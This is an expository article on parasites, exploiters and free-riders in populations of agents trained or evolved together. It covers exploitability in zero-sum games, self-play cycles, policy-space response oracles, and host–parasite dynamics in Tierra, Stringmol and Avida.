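# Parasites and exploiters in populations of agents trained together

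## What parasites and exploiters are, and how agents are trained together

Parasites and exploiters are agents that do well at the expense of particular other agents. They tend to appear when people evolve or train many agents together, often without anyone planning for them. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a short program that copies itself, a neural network that plays StarCraft, or a language model that negotiates with other language models. Research on the subject comes from both artificial evolution and game theory. A famous early case in artificial evolution is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs in which some came to run their neighbours' copying code. In game theory, George Brown and Julia Robinson asked in 1951 whether two players who keep adjusting to each other's past moves ever settle down.

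A parasite gains by using the resources or work of another agent, called its host, and does worse or fails without that host. A website that copies a newspaper's articles and sells advertising beside them is a parasite because it saves the cost of reporters and would have nothing left to publish if the newspaper closed.

An exploiter is an agent optimised to beat one particular opponent or group, called its victim, by taking advantage of the victim's mistakes. It is often weak against everyone else, like a club tennis player who spends all winter practising serves to one rival's poor backhand, then beats that rival and loses to most of the other members. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use the term adversarial policy for an exploiter that wins only through legal actions in the shared environment, without tampering with the victim's inputs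 or code.

A free-rider takes a share of a group's reward while contributing little or nothing, like a student who misses every meeting of a group project but receives the group's mark. Agents are tempted to free-ride in many social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Free-riding overlaps with parasitism, since the idle student also lives off other people's work, but a free-rider takes from a shared reward given to the group and does not need a particular host.

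### How a population changes

Populations of agents change in two main ways. In evolution, agents that succeed leave more copies of themselves, with small random changes, so the population can change even if no single agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions. Much of the theory is nearly the same for both methods. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) treat the step that produces an improved agent as a black box, so it could use either one.

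Co-training means evolving or training agents together, so that each one's success depends on what the others currently do. Unlike a maze, an opponent that is also learning changes while the agent learns, so habits the agent picked up earlier may be useless or harmful against the current opponent. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes two resulting problems. Many learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge, because that guarantee requires a fixed environment. Agents can also overfit to their training partners, playing well with them but badly with unfamiliar agents.

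Each agent is part of the others' environment, so it can influence what they learn. Opponent shaping means acting to steer how another agent learns, for one's own benefit or for mutual benefit. The designer can also influence learning by setting the virulence of a parasite or exploiter, which is how strongly it is rewarded for defeating its opponent completely. The term comes from the biology of disease.

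### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory has a good measure of how open an agent is to exploiters in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. A best response to a policy, or to a mixture of policies, is the strategy that gets the highest average payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In these games, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the game's value, which the player can secure even against the strongest possible opponent.

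Exploitability is how much a best response earns against a policy beyond that value. For a policy π,

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

where u(π′, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays π′ against π, and v is the value of the game to that opponent. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no opponent can do better than the value.

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and so scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game on average. Always playing rock scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. Playing each move a third of the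 time would reduce the player's exploitability to 0.

Constant paper is a simple example of an exploiter. It beats this one victim, but constant scissors wins every game against it, so its own exploitability is 1, which is the maximum and ten times the victim's.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a large game such as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10^160 decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore freeze the agent they want to test and train a second agent to beat it. Whatever the second agent wins beyond the game's value is a lower bound on the first agent's exploitability. They also warn that equally exploitable players can differ greatly in strength. A strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. The amount of training needed to find the exploit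 is also informative.

### Why a high win rate is not enough

Most people judge a player by how often it wins, which is sensible when a game is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a player's average win rate can hide which opponents it loses to. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go, involving the program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using a policy network, which proposes moves.

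| Win rate of | against value-network AlphaGo | against policy-network AlphaGo | against Zen | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo | – | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo | 30% | – | 100% | 65% |
| Zen | 60% | 0% | – | 30% |

The policy-network version has the best average because it beats Zen so often. But it loses 70% of its games against the value-network version, so its exploitability is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The true figure could be higher, because a fourth player might beat it more often. In the equilibrium mixture, a player draws one of the three programs at random before each game. The value-network version is drawn 62.5% of the time, Zen 25%, and the policy-network version only 12.5%, despite its having the best average.

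Ratings have the same problem. The Elo system, used in chess, rates each player with a single number, and here it gives the policy-network version a 59% chance of winning the match that it actually loses 70% of the time. Entering more copies of Zen would raise that version's rating further. Rankings can be wrong even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that a player who narrowly beats both rivals can be rated below one who narrowly loses to that player but easily beats the third.

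Cycles cause more trouble during training than during rating. Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, and in its simplest form, the only opponent is the latest copy. This works well in transitive games, where an agent that beats the latest copy also beats all the older ones. But many games are not purely transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove that any game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others. For example, if simple self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts with an agent that plays rock, its successor plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again, so the agents don't improve even though each one beats its predecessor.

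Neural networks that learn in small steps do the same thing more smoothly. *GARIP* (2026) describes the latest policy as orbiting the equilibrium without reaching it. The effect also appears in large systems. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, compared training schemes for a StarCraft agent and found that plain self-play produced agents with high ratings that had lost more of their ability to beat earlier versions.

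### Training against a population

The oldest fix is to give the learner a longer memory. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses a best response in every round to the average of all the opponent's past moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) traces the process in rock-paper-scissors. With ties broken in the order rock, paper, scissors, both players choose rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in longer and longer runs. After 9 rounds the counts are 1, 3 and 5, and a best response to that average (rock) scores (5 − 3)/9, or about 0.22 per game. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and a best response scores about 0.022.

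Robinson proved that these averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but the guarantee doesn't cover the latest move. In the example, the player chooses rock in each of the 61 rounds after round 900, so its current behaviour during those rounds is as exploitable as possible. For trained agents, using the average means keeping the past versions and drawing one at random before each game.

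Convergence can also be very slow. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct zero-sum games in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks only in inverse proportion to the k-th root of the number of rounds, for any whole number k of 2 or more. In their game for k = 8, which has 76 actions per player, halving the distance takes about 256 times as many rounds.

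Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, generalise the idea. The procedure starts with a small population, perhaps a single agent that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the members of the population against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute from the table a mixture over the population, for instance its Nash equilibrium.
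3. Train a new agent to be a best response to opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

The mixture determines which algorithm results. Putting all the weight on the newest agent gives plain self-play, equal weight on all past agents gives fictitious play, and the Nash mixture gives double oracle, an older algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the procedure with the Nash mixture first adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is all paper, so it then adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is a third each. No response earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the procedure stops, whereas plain self-play would return to rock.

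With exact best responses and the Nash mixture, this procedure reaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game in finitely many steps, but it can take many. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that computes the mixture from the population's own payoff table, there are games in which the procedure must add every strategy or it never reaches an equilibrium. In practice, the best responses are also approximate, since each comes from a full run of reinforcement learning. Most social dilemmas are not zero-sum, and outside zero-sum games fictitious play has no general guarantee of approaching an equilibrium. The procedure with exact best responses and the Nash mixture still reaches one in finite two-player games, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that its agents then overfit to that equilibrium.

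Researchers disagree about whether these more elaborate methods are worth using. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) agrees that naive self-play can end in a maximally exploitable policy. But in 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, the methods descended from fictitious play and double oracle did not beat well-tuned versions of ordinary reinforcement learning that included a penalty on extreme policies. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the general principle as penalising the learner for straying from a reference policy. A fixed reference stops the cycling but leaves some exploitability, while an exact method that resets the reference from time to time converges to equilibrium. So a population is one way to stop the cycling, but for games of this size it may take more computation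 than necessary. For StarCraft, Vinyals and colleagues kept the population and added exploiters as training partners. They called the result a league, meaning a training population of current and frozen past agents with different roles.

### Do cycles fade as players improve?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) claim in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, in the games people actually play, cycles are more common at some levels of skill than at others. This matters because if cycles were equally common at every level, a strong agent would be no safer from exploiters than a weak one. Following Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, they separate skill from style and compare a game's strategies to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of styles that beat one another in circles. The shape is widest somewhere in the middle and narrows towards the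 best players, where results depend mostly on skill.

The middle is provably very wide, since Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the construction, each player spends the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a fixed table that specifies which one loses, and the player with that number resigns. Because the table's entries can be chosen freely, it can define a cycle of any length up to the number of identities. These strategies belong in the middle because players who use them are neither playing well nor trying to lose.

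The evidence for the narrow tip is experimental. For each game, the researchers sampled about 1,000 agents, mostly search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. They took the agents in the equilibrium mixture as the top layer, removed them, and repeated the process on the remaining agents to find each lower layer. In nine real games, the layers were largest in the middle. Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields that theorists study but few people play for fun, did not have this shape. The researchers also simulated training with populations of different sizes. Small populations cycled, while nearly all populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in the sample.

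This is fair evidence about the sampled agents but weaker evidence about the best possible play. Agents of one family, differing in search depth and random seed, may share blind spots that a different kind of opponent would find, and the Go games were played on a 3×3 board. KataGo, a program that plays at a superhuman level on the full board, has since been shown to lose to some very weak players, which challenges the claim.

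## Tierra: programs that run other programs' copying code

Unlike the games discussed so far, Tierra has no score or rules for deciding a winner. It is a simulated computer whose memory fills with short programs that copy themselves, and a program succeeds only by leaving more copies than its neighbours do. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it in 1990 and published the first results the next year (Ray, 1991). According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time the system ran without crashing. Parasites were among the first programs to evolve.

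### The rules of the system

Ray gives two main reasons in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* for simulating a computer instead of using a real one. Programs evolving in a real machine's code might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate. Also, almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program.

Tierra's memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of it and has its own simulated processor, with a few registers (slots that hold numbers) and a pointer to the next instruction. The processors take turns running briefly. When programs fill about 80% of the memory, the system starts killing them from the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up a place when it makes an error, so old and faulty programs tend to die first.

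Variation comes from random errors. The system flips about one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, for instance by adding two instead of one.

Only a block's owner can write to it, but any program may read or run the code inside. A jump in Tierra is followed by a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of the exact address used in most machine code. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions. A jump followed by 0011, for example, leads to the nearest 1100. The 0s and 1s are instructions that do nothing when executed, so they work only as labels. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which interact when their shapes match.

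### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Every run starts with a single program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote by hand and calls the ancestor. Its layout, numbering the instructions from 0, is roughly this:

| Instructions | Function |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The pattern 1111, which marks the beginning |
| 4–22 | Find the beginning and the end, and subtract to get the length |
| 23–38 | Reserve memory for the offspring, call the copying routine, split off the offspring, repeat |
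| 40–43 | The pattern 1100, which marks the copying routine |
| 44–74 | The copying routine |
| 75–78 | The pattern 1110, which marks the end |

Suppose a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42. This turns a 0 into a 1, so the label of the copying routine changes from 1100 to 1110, which is the label for the end of the program. When the mutant searches forward for its end, it stops at instruction 43 instead of 78 and calculates its length as 45. It reserves 45 instructions of memory for its offspring and copies only instructions 0 to 44. The mutant still contains a copying routine but has lost the label for it, so it needs to use a neighbour's. Its offspring also needs a neighbour's, because it has no copying routine.

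The 45-instruction offspring cannot reproduce alone. Near an ordinary program it can:

1. It measures itself, gets 45, and reserves a block of that size.
2. It calls the routine labelled 1100. It contains no such label, so the search continues into neighbouring memory and finds the host's.
3. Its processor runs the host's copying routine. The registers still hold the parasite's address and length, so the routine copies the parasite.
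4. The routine ends with a return instruction, which sends the processor back to the parasite's own code. The parasite splits off its offspring and starts again.

The parasite runs the host's copying code on its own processor time and changes nothing in the host, so it harms the host only by competing for memory. It competes well because it is 35 instructions shorter. The copying routine executes 10 instructions for each one it copies, so the parasite saves about 350 of the roughly 800 executed instructions that the ancestor needs to copy itself. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, says this makes the parasite almost twice as fast as the host. Parasites typically appear within the first few million executed instructions of a run.

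### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Over about a billion executed instructions, Ray observed a sequence of defences and counter-attacks. The first defence was resistance to parasites, which appeared among programs of 79 instructions. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these resistant hosts, it reproduced for a while and then died out. The same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Ray doesn't say which change in the code produced the resistance. Programs of 79 instructions sometimes dominated for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread.

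A 51-instruction parasite got past the defence. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing instruction 39. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant host, and none could invade.

Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites. One had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's, and two of the changes mattered. Its copying routine ended by jumping back into the hyper-parasite's reproduction code instead of returning to the caller, and it measured itself again after every reproduction. A parasite that called this routine therefore never got its processor back. The processor ran the hyper-parasite's self-measuring code, which replaced the parasite's address and length in the registers with the hyper-parasite's, and from then on it made copies of the hyper-parasite. *The Surprising Creativity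 of Digital Evolution* calls this energy parasitism because it takes processor time, while ordinary parasites use only information. Hyper-parasites can also reproduce alone, so they don't depend on parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

The survivors were closely related, and among them programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups. One had 61 instructions. To measure itself again, it jumped to a pattern at the end of a program instead of one at its own beginning. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour, and execution continued into the start of the original program. Without such a neighbour, the jump failed. Ray thinks this arrangement spread because it allowed shorter programs. The programs that used it were 24% smaller than the ancestor, partly because their labels had three instructions instead of four.

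It also made the programs exploitable, because each program's processor briefly passed through the gap between neighbours. Cheaters of only 27 instructions occupied these gaps. When a processor entered a gap, the cheater's code loaded its own address and length into the registers, and the processor then copied the cheater.

### Population cycles and diversity

To study ecology separately from evolution, Ray set the mutation rate to zero. Evolution could still continue, because parasites copy code imprecisely and move pieces of it between programs. Ray therefore also required offspring to be identical to their parents.

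Under these conditions, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. When hosts are common, parasites multiply faster than hosts. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within the search limit, so their calls fail. Each failure counts as an error and moves the parasite up the queue towards death. The hosts then recover and the cycle repeats.

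Parasites also seemed to preserve diversity. Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes and ran it for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight smallest sizes remained. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting community, 15 host sizes survived along with the parasite. Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others from disappearing. The parasite probably held back the small, fast hosts that would otherwise have crowded out the larger ones. But this was only one comparison, and Ray did not test that explanation.

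A program can depend on another program's code without being a parasite. Ray cut the ancestor into two overlapping pieces, of 46 and 64 instructions, each lacking something it needed to reproduce. They could copy themselves only when together, and they formed a stable partnership. Ray did not know whether evolution had ever produced such a pair on its own.

### Which rules made parasitism possible

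Ray programmed no parasites, but several of Tierra's rules made it easy for them to evolve. *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs* points out that a jump in Tierra can land in a neighbour's code as easily as in the program's own, which makes parasites much less surprising. If programs could not run each other's code, or if the search stopped at a program's own boundary, the 45-instruction mutant would have died.

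In Core War, a game in which programs fight over a shared memory, they destroy each other by overwriting. Tierra bans programs from overwriting living neighbours, so they exploited each other by borrowing code and capturing processors.

The division of processor time also affects how much parasites gain from being short. In the communities whose ecology Ray studied closely, the rules favoured small programs. Giving every program an equal slice has this effect, because a short program then finishes copying itself sooner. If slices instead grow in proportion to length, a program half as long gets half the time, and most of the parasite's speed advantage disappears. Programs can exploit this kind of rule by reserving more memory than they need. In one long run, Ray found a program 36 instructions long that reserved 72 instructions of memory for each offspring. Slices depended on the size of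 the reserved block, so the program got twice as much processor time as its length justified.

Ray did nothing to suppress any of this, since the purpose of the system was to produce diversity.

### When programs copy one another

Tierra's programs copy themselves, whereas in Stringmol, a system modelled loosely on the chemistry of early life, each program binds to another and copies it. A parasite in Stringmol is a program that others copy but that does not copy them. It can discard its copying code and keep only the part that binds, so it can be very short. Biologists have argued that parasites are inevitable in systems like this, and in early versions of Stringmol, where any program could meet any other, parasites soon drove the whole population to extinction.

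In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) put the programs on a grid of 12,500 cells and let each one bind only to its immediate neighbours. Every run started with 100 copies of a hand-written program. Of 20 runs, 12 still died out, and the other eight survived for two million time steps.

The surviving populations lasted because they formed moving waves. Hosts, the programs that copy others, spread into empty cells at the front while parasites multiplied behind them. Parasites could then destroy nearby hosts without reaching those at the front. The same protection had appeared in earlier models of early life, which treated copying as a single step and so could include many more individuals. But the waves take time to form, and many runs collapsed before they did.

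Tierra's hosts survived without a grid, probably for two reasons. The search limit confines parasites to nearby hosts. More importantly, a host in Tierra keeps running while a parasite uses its code, whereas parasitism directly harms a Stringmol host because a program that is copying a parasite cannot copy anything else until it finishes.

In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues traced most closely, the first major defence worked by wasting time. Before copying its partner, a program overwrote itself with its own code, leaving itself unchanged. This could help by reducing the parasite's relative speed advantage. If copying takes 60 steps for a host and 30 for a parasite, the parasite is twice as fast. Adding 60 steps to both raises the totals to 120 and 90, so the parasite is only a third faster. The defence was far from complete. With it in place, copying a parasite took 129 steps and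 copying a host took 183. This relative gap was wider than early in the run, when the counts were 188 and 230, because shorter programs had evolved in the meantime.

A more selective defence followed, in which control passed to the partner partway through the process and copying went ahead only if the partner contained the code to pass control back. Short parasites lacked that code, so the reaction was unproductive and they did not multiply. But new parasites soon had it, because parasites in Stringmol mostly arise as damaged copies of the current hosts and inherit the code needed to pass the hosts' checks. The parasite that overcame immunity in Tierra instead descended from an earlier parasite.

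After 1.5 million steps, the hosts had two further checks, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasitism. With parasites so rare, the defences brought little benefit. Hosts with simpler code took over, and by the end of the run parasites had returned. All eight surviving runs evolved some way of slowing copying, although the details varied.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the Stringmol researchers began with a hand-written copier, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with random bytes. They generated 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, then repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result as one program, and cut it in half again. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Such programs had also emerged in simulations from the 1990s, but mainly through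 lucky starting conditions or mutation. Here they appeared about as often with mutation switched off, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the main cause was programs modifying themselves and one another.

Later work by some of the same researchers revised that conclusion. The 2024 study could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for individual programs. The interacting soup produced its first self-copier after about 5 million programs on average. Random sampling took 29 million programs when the bytes were drawn completely at random, but only 450,000 when about half of them were valid instructions. So interaction lets self-copiers spread, but it is not an especially good way to find them.

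Whether self-copiers arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in a language with only one instruction. The shortest self-copier they could write by hand in that language was 60 bytes long. None arose in a variant of the language either, even though it allowed a self-copier of 25 bytes.

Programs in these soups exploit each other more crudely than Tierra's parasites do. A self-copier overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, which Tierra's write protection would prevent. The partner supplies only space, as a block of zeros could, so it isn't really a host.

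Self-copying programs can destroy useful code. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave random 32-byte programs arithmetic problems and let those that solved them interact more often. The first successful self-copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve problems, and the number of problems solved fell. Later copiers used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for problem-solving code. The number of problems solved then recovered and grew. The compact copiers also took over when there were no problems to solve, because they survived mutations better, but this took longer.

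### How far evolution went in Tierra

Ray bases his description of the arms race on a few programs that he isolated and examined, and he gives no count of how often each stage recurs across runs. He studied ecology closely only in communities whose rules favoured small programs. In long runs without that bias, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs about 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. Ray did not study the parasites in those communities as closely.

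Researchers have also disagreed about Ray's claim that evolution in Tierra is open-ended, meaning it keeps producing new forms. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* quotes the physicist Chris Adami's view that with Tierra "the universality of life was proven", but argues that Tierra's programs do not meet Ray's own definition of life, which requires open-ended evolution.

The measurements support the sceptics. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of each program's code affects its behaviour towards other programs, in a run of 6 billion instructions. Programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, while a program of 397 instructions from late in the run contained about 34. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that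 a different test, which tracks how new adaptations accumulate, classifies the fossil record, but not Tierra, as unbounded evolution.

Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that the result depends on how one defines a program's behaviour. The usual explanation is that programs soon exhaust the opportunities in a simple environment. Adami's group did obtain rising complexity in Avida, a similar system, by giving programs extra processor time for solving arithmetic problems.

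## Avida: parasites that push their hosts to become more complex

Adami's group evolved increasingly complex programs in Avida by rewarding them for harder computations. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues at Michigan State University later asked whether parasites could have the same effect without such rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), they compared populations of self-copying programs that evolved with and without parasites.

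Researchers wrote Avida's parasites and added them to the population, whereas Tierra's arose by mutation. Avida's parasites are also more harmful than Tierra's, because they take most of their host's processor time.

### How a parasite infects a host

A host in Avida needs a resource to reproduce, and it obtains the resource by computing a logic function on binary numbers from its environment. Any of nine functions will do, and in this experiment the harder ones brought no greater reward than the easy ones. The programs' instruction set has only one logic operation, NAND, which outputs 0 when both input bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program has to build the other eight functions out of NANDs, and the researchers measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of NANDs needed to compute it.

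| Complexity (fewest NANDs) | Functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT |
| 4 | NOR, XOR |
| 5 | EQU |

EQU outputs 1 when two bits are equal. It applies a NOT to the output of XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ, so it needs one more NAND than XOR does. The shortest program that computes EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must fit together exactly.

Parasites compute the same functions, but use them to get into hosts. A parasite can infect a host only if the two share at least one function, and a host can carry only one parasite at a time. Once inside, the parasite takes 80% of the host's processor time and uses it to copy itself. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, compare this way of infecting hosts to that of viruses that attach to the surface receptors bacteria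 use to take in food.

Every run in the 2014 experiment started with a single host that could compute only NOT. The researchers soon added 400 parasites that could also compute only NOT. Each run had time for roughly 8,000 host generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, and the world had room for 14,400 hosts.

### The main result

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Average complexity also rose much faster with parasites and reached a much higher level. An earlier Avida experiment without parasites produced EQU in 23 of 50 populations, but it gave hosts larger rewards for harder functions.

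Complexity rose slightly even without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain this with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's image of a drunk who staggers at random out of a pub and eventually reaches the kerb, because the pub wall blocks the other direction. The ancestor already used one of the simplest functions, and a host with no function cannot reproduce, so random changes could only maintain or raise complexity. The parasite-free populations show how much complexity rises through this drift alone.

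In another 50 runs, the researchers removed all the parasites halfway through. The hosts in these runs ended up much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, though still more complex than hosts that never had any. Parasites therefore have to stay in the population to have their full effect.

A host that computes EQU has an advantage over one that computes NOT only because fewer parasites can infect it. It obtains no more of the resource, and it may reproduce more slowly because its program has more to do.

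### Why an arms race is not enough

In Avida, a complex function protects a host no better than a simple one. A host that computes EQU is just as open to a parasite with EQU as a NOT host is to a parasite with NOT. Many biologists would explain this result as an arms race, like the one in which cheetahs and gazelles may have driven each other to run faster, but a faster gazelle is safer from every slower cheetah. Avida hosts seldom needed a harder function even for their first escape. The first new function to evolve was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT, and the average complexity of the first new function was only 1.10. Hosts could have kept switching between NOT and NAND forever with the parasites following them, much as simple self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors.

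Zaman and colleagues argue that hosts couldn't escape by returning to earlier functions because the parasites kept the ability to infect earlier hosts. If most hosts have switched from NOT to NAND, a parasite that gains NAND and keeps NOT can infect both the new hosts and any old ones that remain, so it has an advantage over a parasite that swaps one for the other. A host that later returns to NOT can still be infected. To escape, it has to evolve a function that few parasites have, and because simple functions usually evolve first, the remaining ones are increasingly complex. Zaman and colleagues call the parasites' retained ability to infect earlier hosts "population-genetic memory". It serves a similar purpose to the stored past opponents used to train game-playing agents, except that the parasites also keep evolving.

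Several measurements fit this account. Parasites came to compute four or five functions on average, while most hosts computed only one. This makes sense because an extra function gives a parasite more hosts to infect but exposes a host to more parasites. The researchers also calculated, for each of the nine functions, what share of the parasites would be unable to infect a host that computed it. As the runs went on, the functions that protected hosts from the most parasites shifted from simple to complex.

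Another test started the hosts and parasites with EQU instead of NOT. Host complexity fell quickly at first, because hosts could escape the parasites by switching to simple functions that were not yet in use. It then levelled off at an average of about 3 or more, well above the level without parasites. So parasites favour hosts that perform functions the parasites cannot yet match, and these functions are complex only once parasites can match the simple ones.

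### Taking the process apart

If memory is the explanation, hosts should become less complex when nothing favours parasites that keep old functions. The researchers tested this with a "challenge" design that used one host and one parasite at a time:

1. Generate mutants of the host and pick one that the current parasite cannot infect.
2. Generate mutants of the parasite and pick one that can infect the new host.
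3. Repeat with the new pair, for 50 rounds in all.

This design keeps the back-and-forth of an arms race but removes the surrounding populations. A parasite needs to infect only the current host, so it gains nothing from being able to infect earlier ones. The hosts were far less complex than in the full experiment, and their complexity did not differ significantly from that of hosts without parasites (p = 0.43). This is strong evidence that attack and counter-attack alone do not produce the effect, but weaker evidence for the role of memory, because the design also removes competition among hosts and all the variety in both populations.

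The frozen design keeps a varied parasite population but prevents it from evolving, which separates the effect of facing many kinds of parasite from the effect of facing parasites that adapt. The researchers saved the parasites from the midpoint of each original run and released them among new hosts. Whenever a parasite reproduced, its offspring received a random genome from the saved set. Hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but much less complex than with parasites that could evolve.

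To test whether a changing set of parasites was enough to explain the hosts' complexity, the researchers replayed the recorded parasite histories, replacing the saved set every 1,000 time units with the next one from the original run. These parasites changed over time but did not respond to the new hosts. Complexity was again higher than without parasites but much lower than in the full experiment.

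The replay result is harder to interpret because the parasites died out in 30 of the 50 replays, compared with 12 of the 50 original runs. Hosts in the replays may have evolved less complexity partly because some of them lived without parasites for part of the run. Extinctions can't explain much of the frozen result, since only 3 of those 49 populations lost their parasites. The best interpretation of the three experiments is that the full effect needs a varied parasite population that keeps adapting to the hosts it encounters.

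### Hosts that change more easily

Parasites also made hosts more evolvable, meaning mutations were more likely to give them useful new abilities. A host that gains a new function before losing its old one can still be infected by its old parasites, and a host that loses the old one first cannot reproduce. A single mutation that swaps one function for another avoids both problems.

Zaman and colleagues counted such mutations by taking the most common host at the end of each run and trying every possible change to a single instruction. Swaps were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference could have been a side effect of computing harder functions, so the researchers also compared pairs of hosts that computed exactly the same functions. Swaps were generally rarer in these pairs, but the hosts that had evolved with parasites still had significantly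 more.

Natural selection cannot favor a program for mutations that have not happened yet, so the researchers propose that lineages whose offspring often swap functions are more likely to survive when parasites evolve to infect them. They compare this to the fast-mutating stretches of DNA in many disease-causing bacteria. They measured the difference in mutations directly but inferred its cause.

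### Parasites and diversity

The 2011 study had already shown that parasites make host populations more diverse. Zaman and colleagues measured diversity with the Shannon index, which is higher when a population contains more types and those types are more equally common. Parasites raised the index by 1.78, equivalent to about six times as many equally common types. When the researchers switched off mutation halfway through the runs, the difference was still 1.15, or about three times as many. Parasites therefore help existing types survive as well as encouraging new ones. Ray had seen something similar in Tierra, but in a single comparison, whereas this analysis covered 41 populations with parasites.

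One likely reason is that parasites adapt to the most common hosts, which gives rare hosts an advantage. Another is that resistant hosts may compete less well when parasites are scarce, so neither resistant nor vulnerable hosts take over. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

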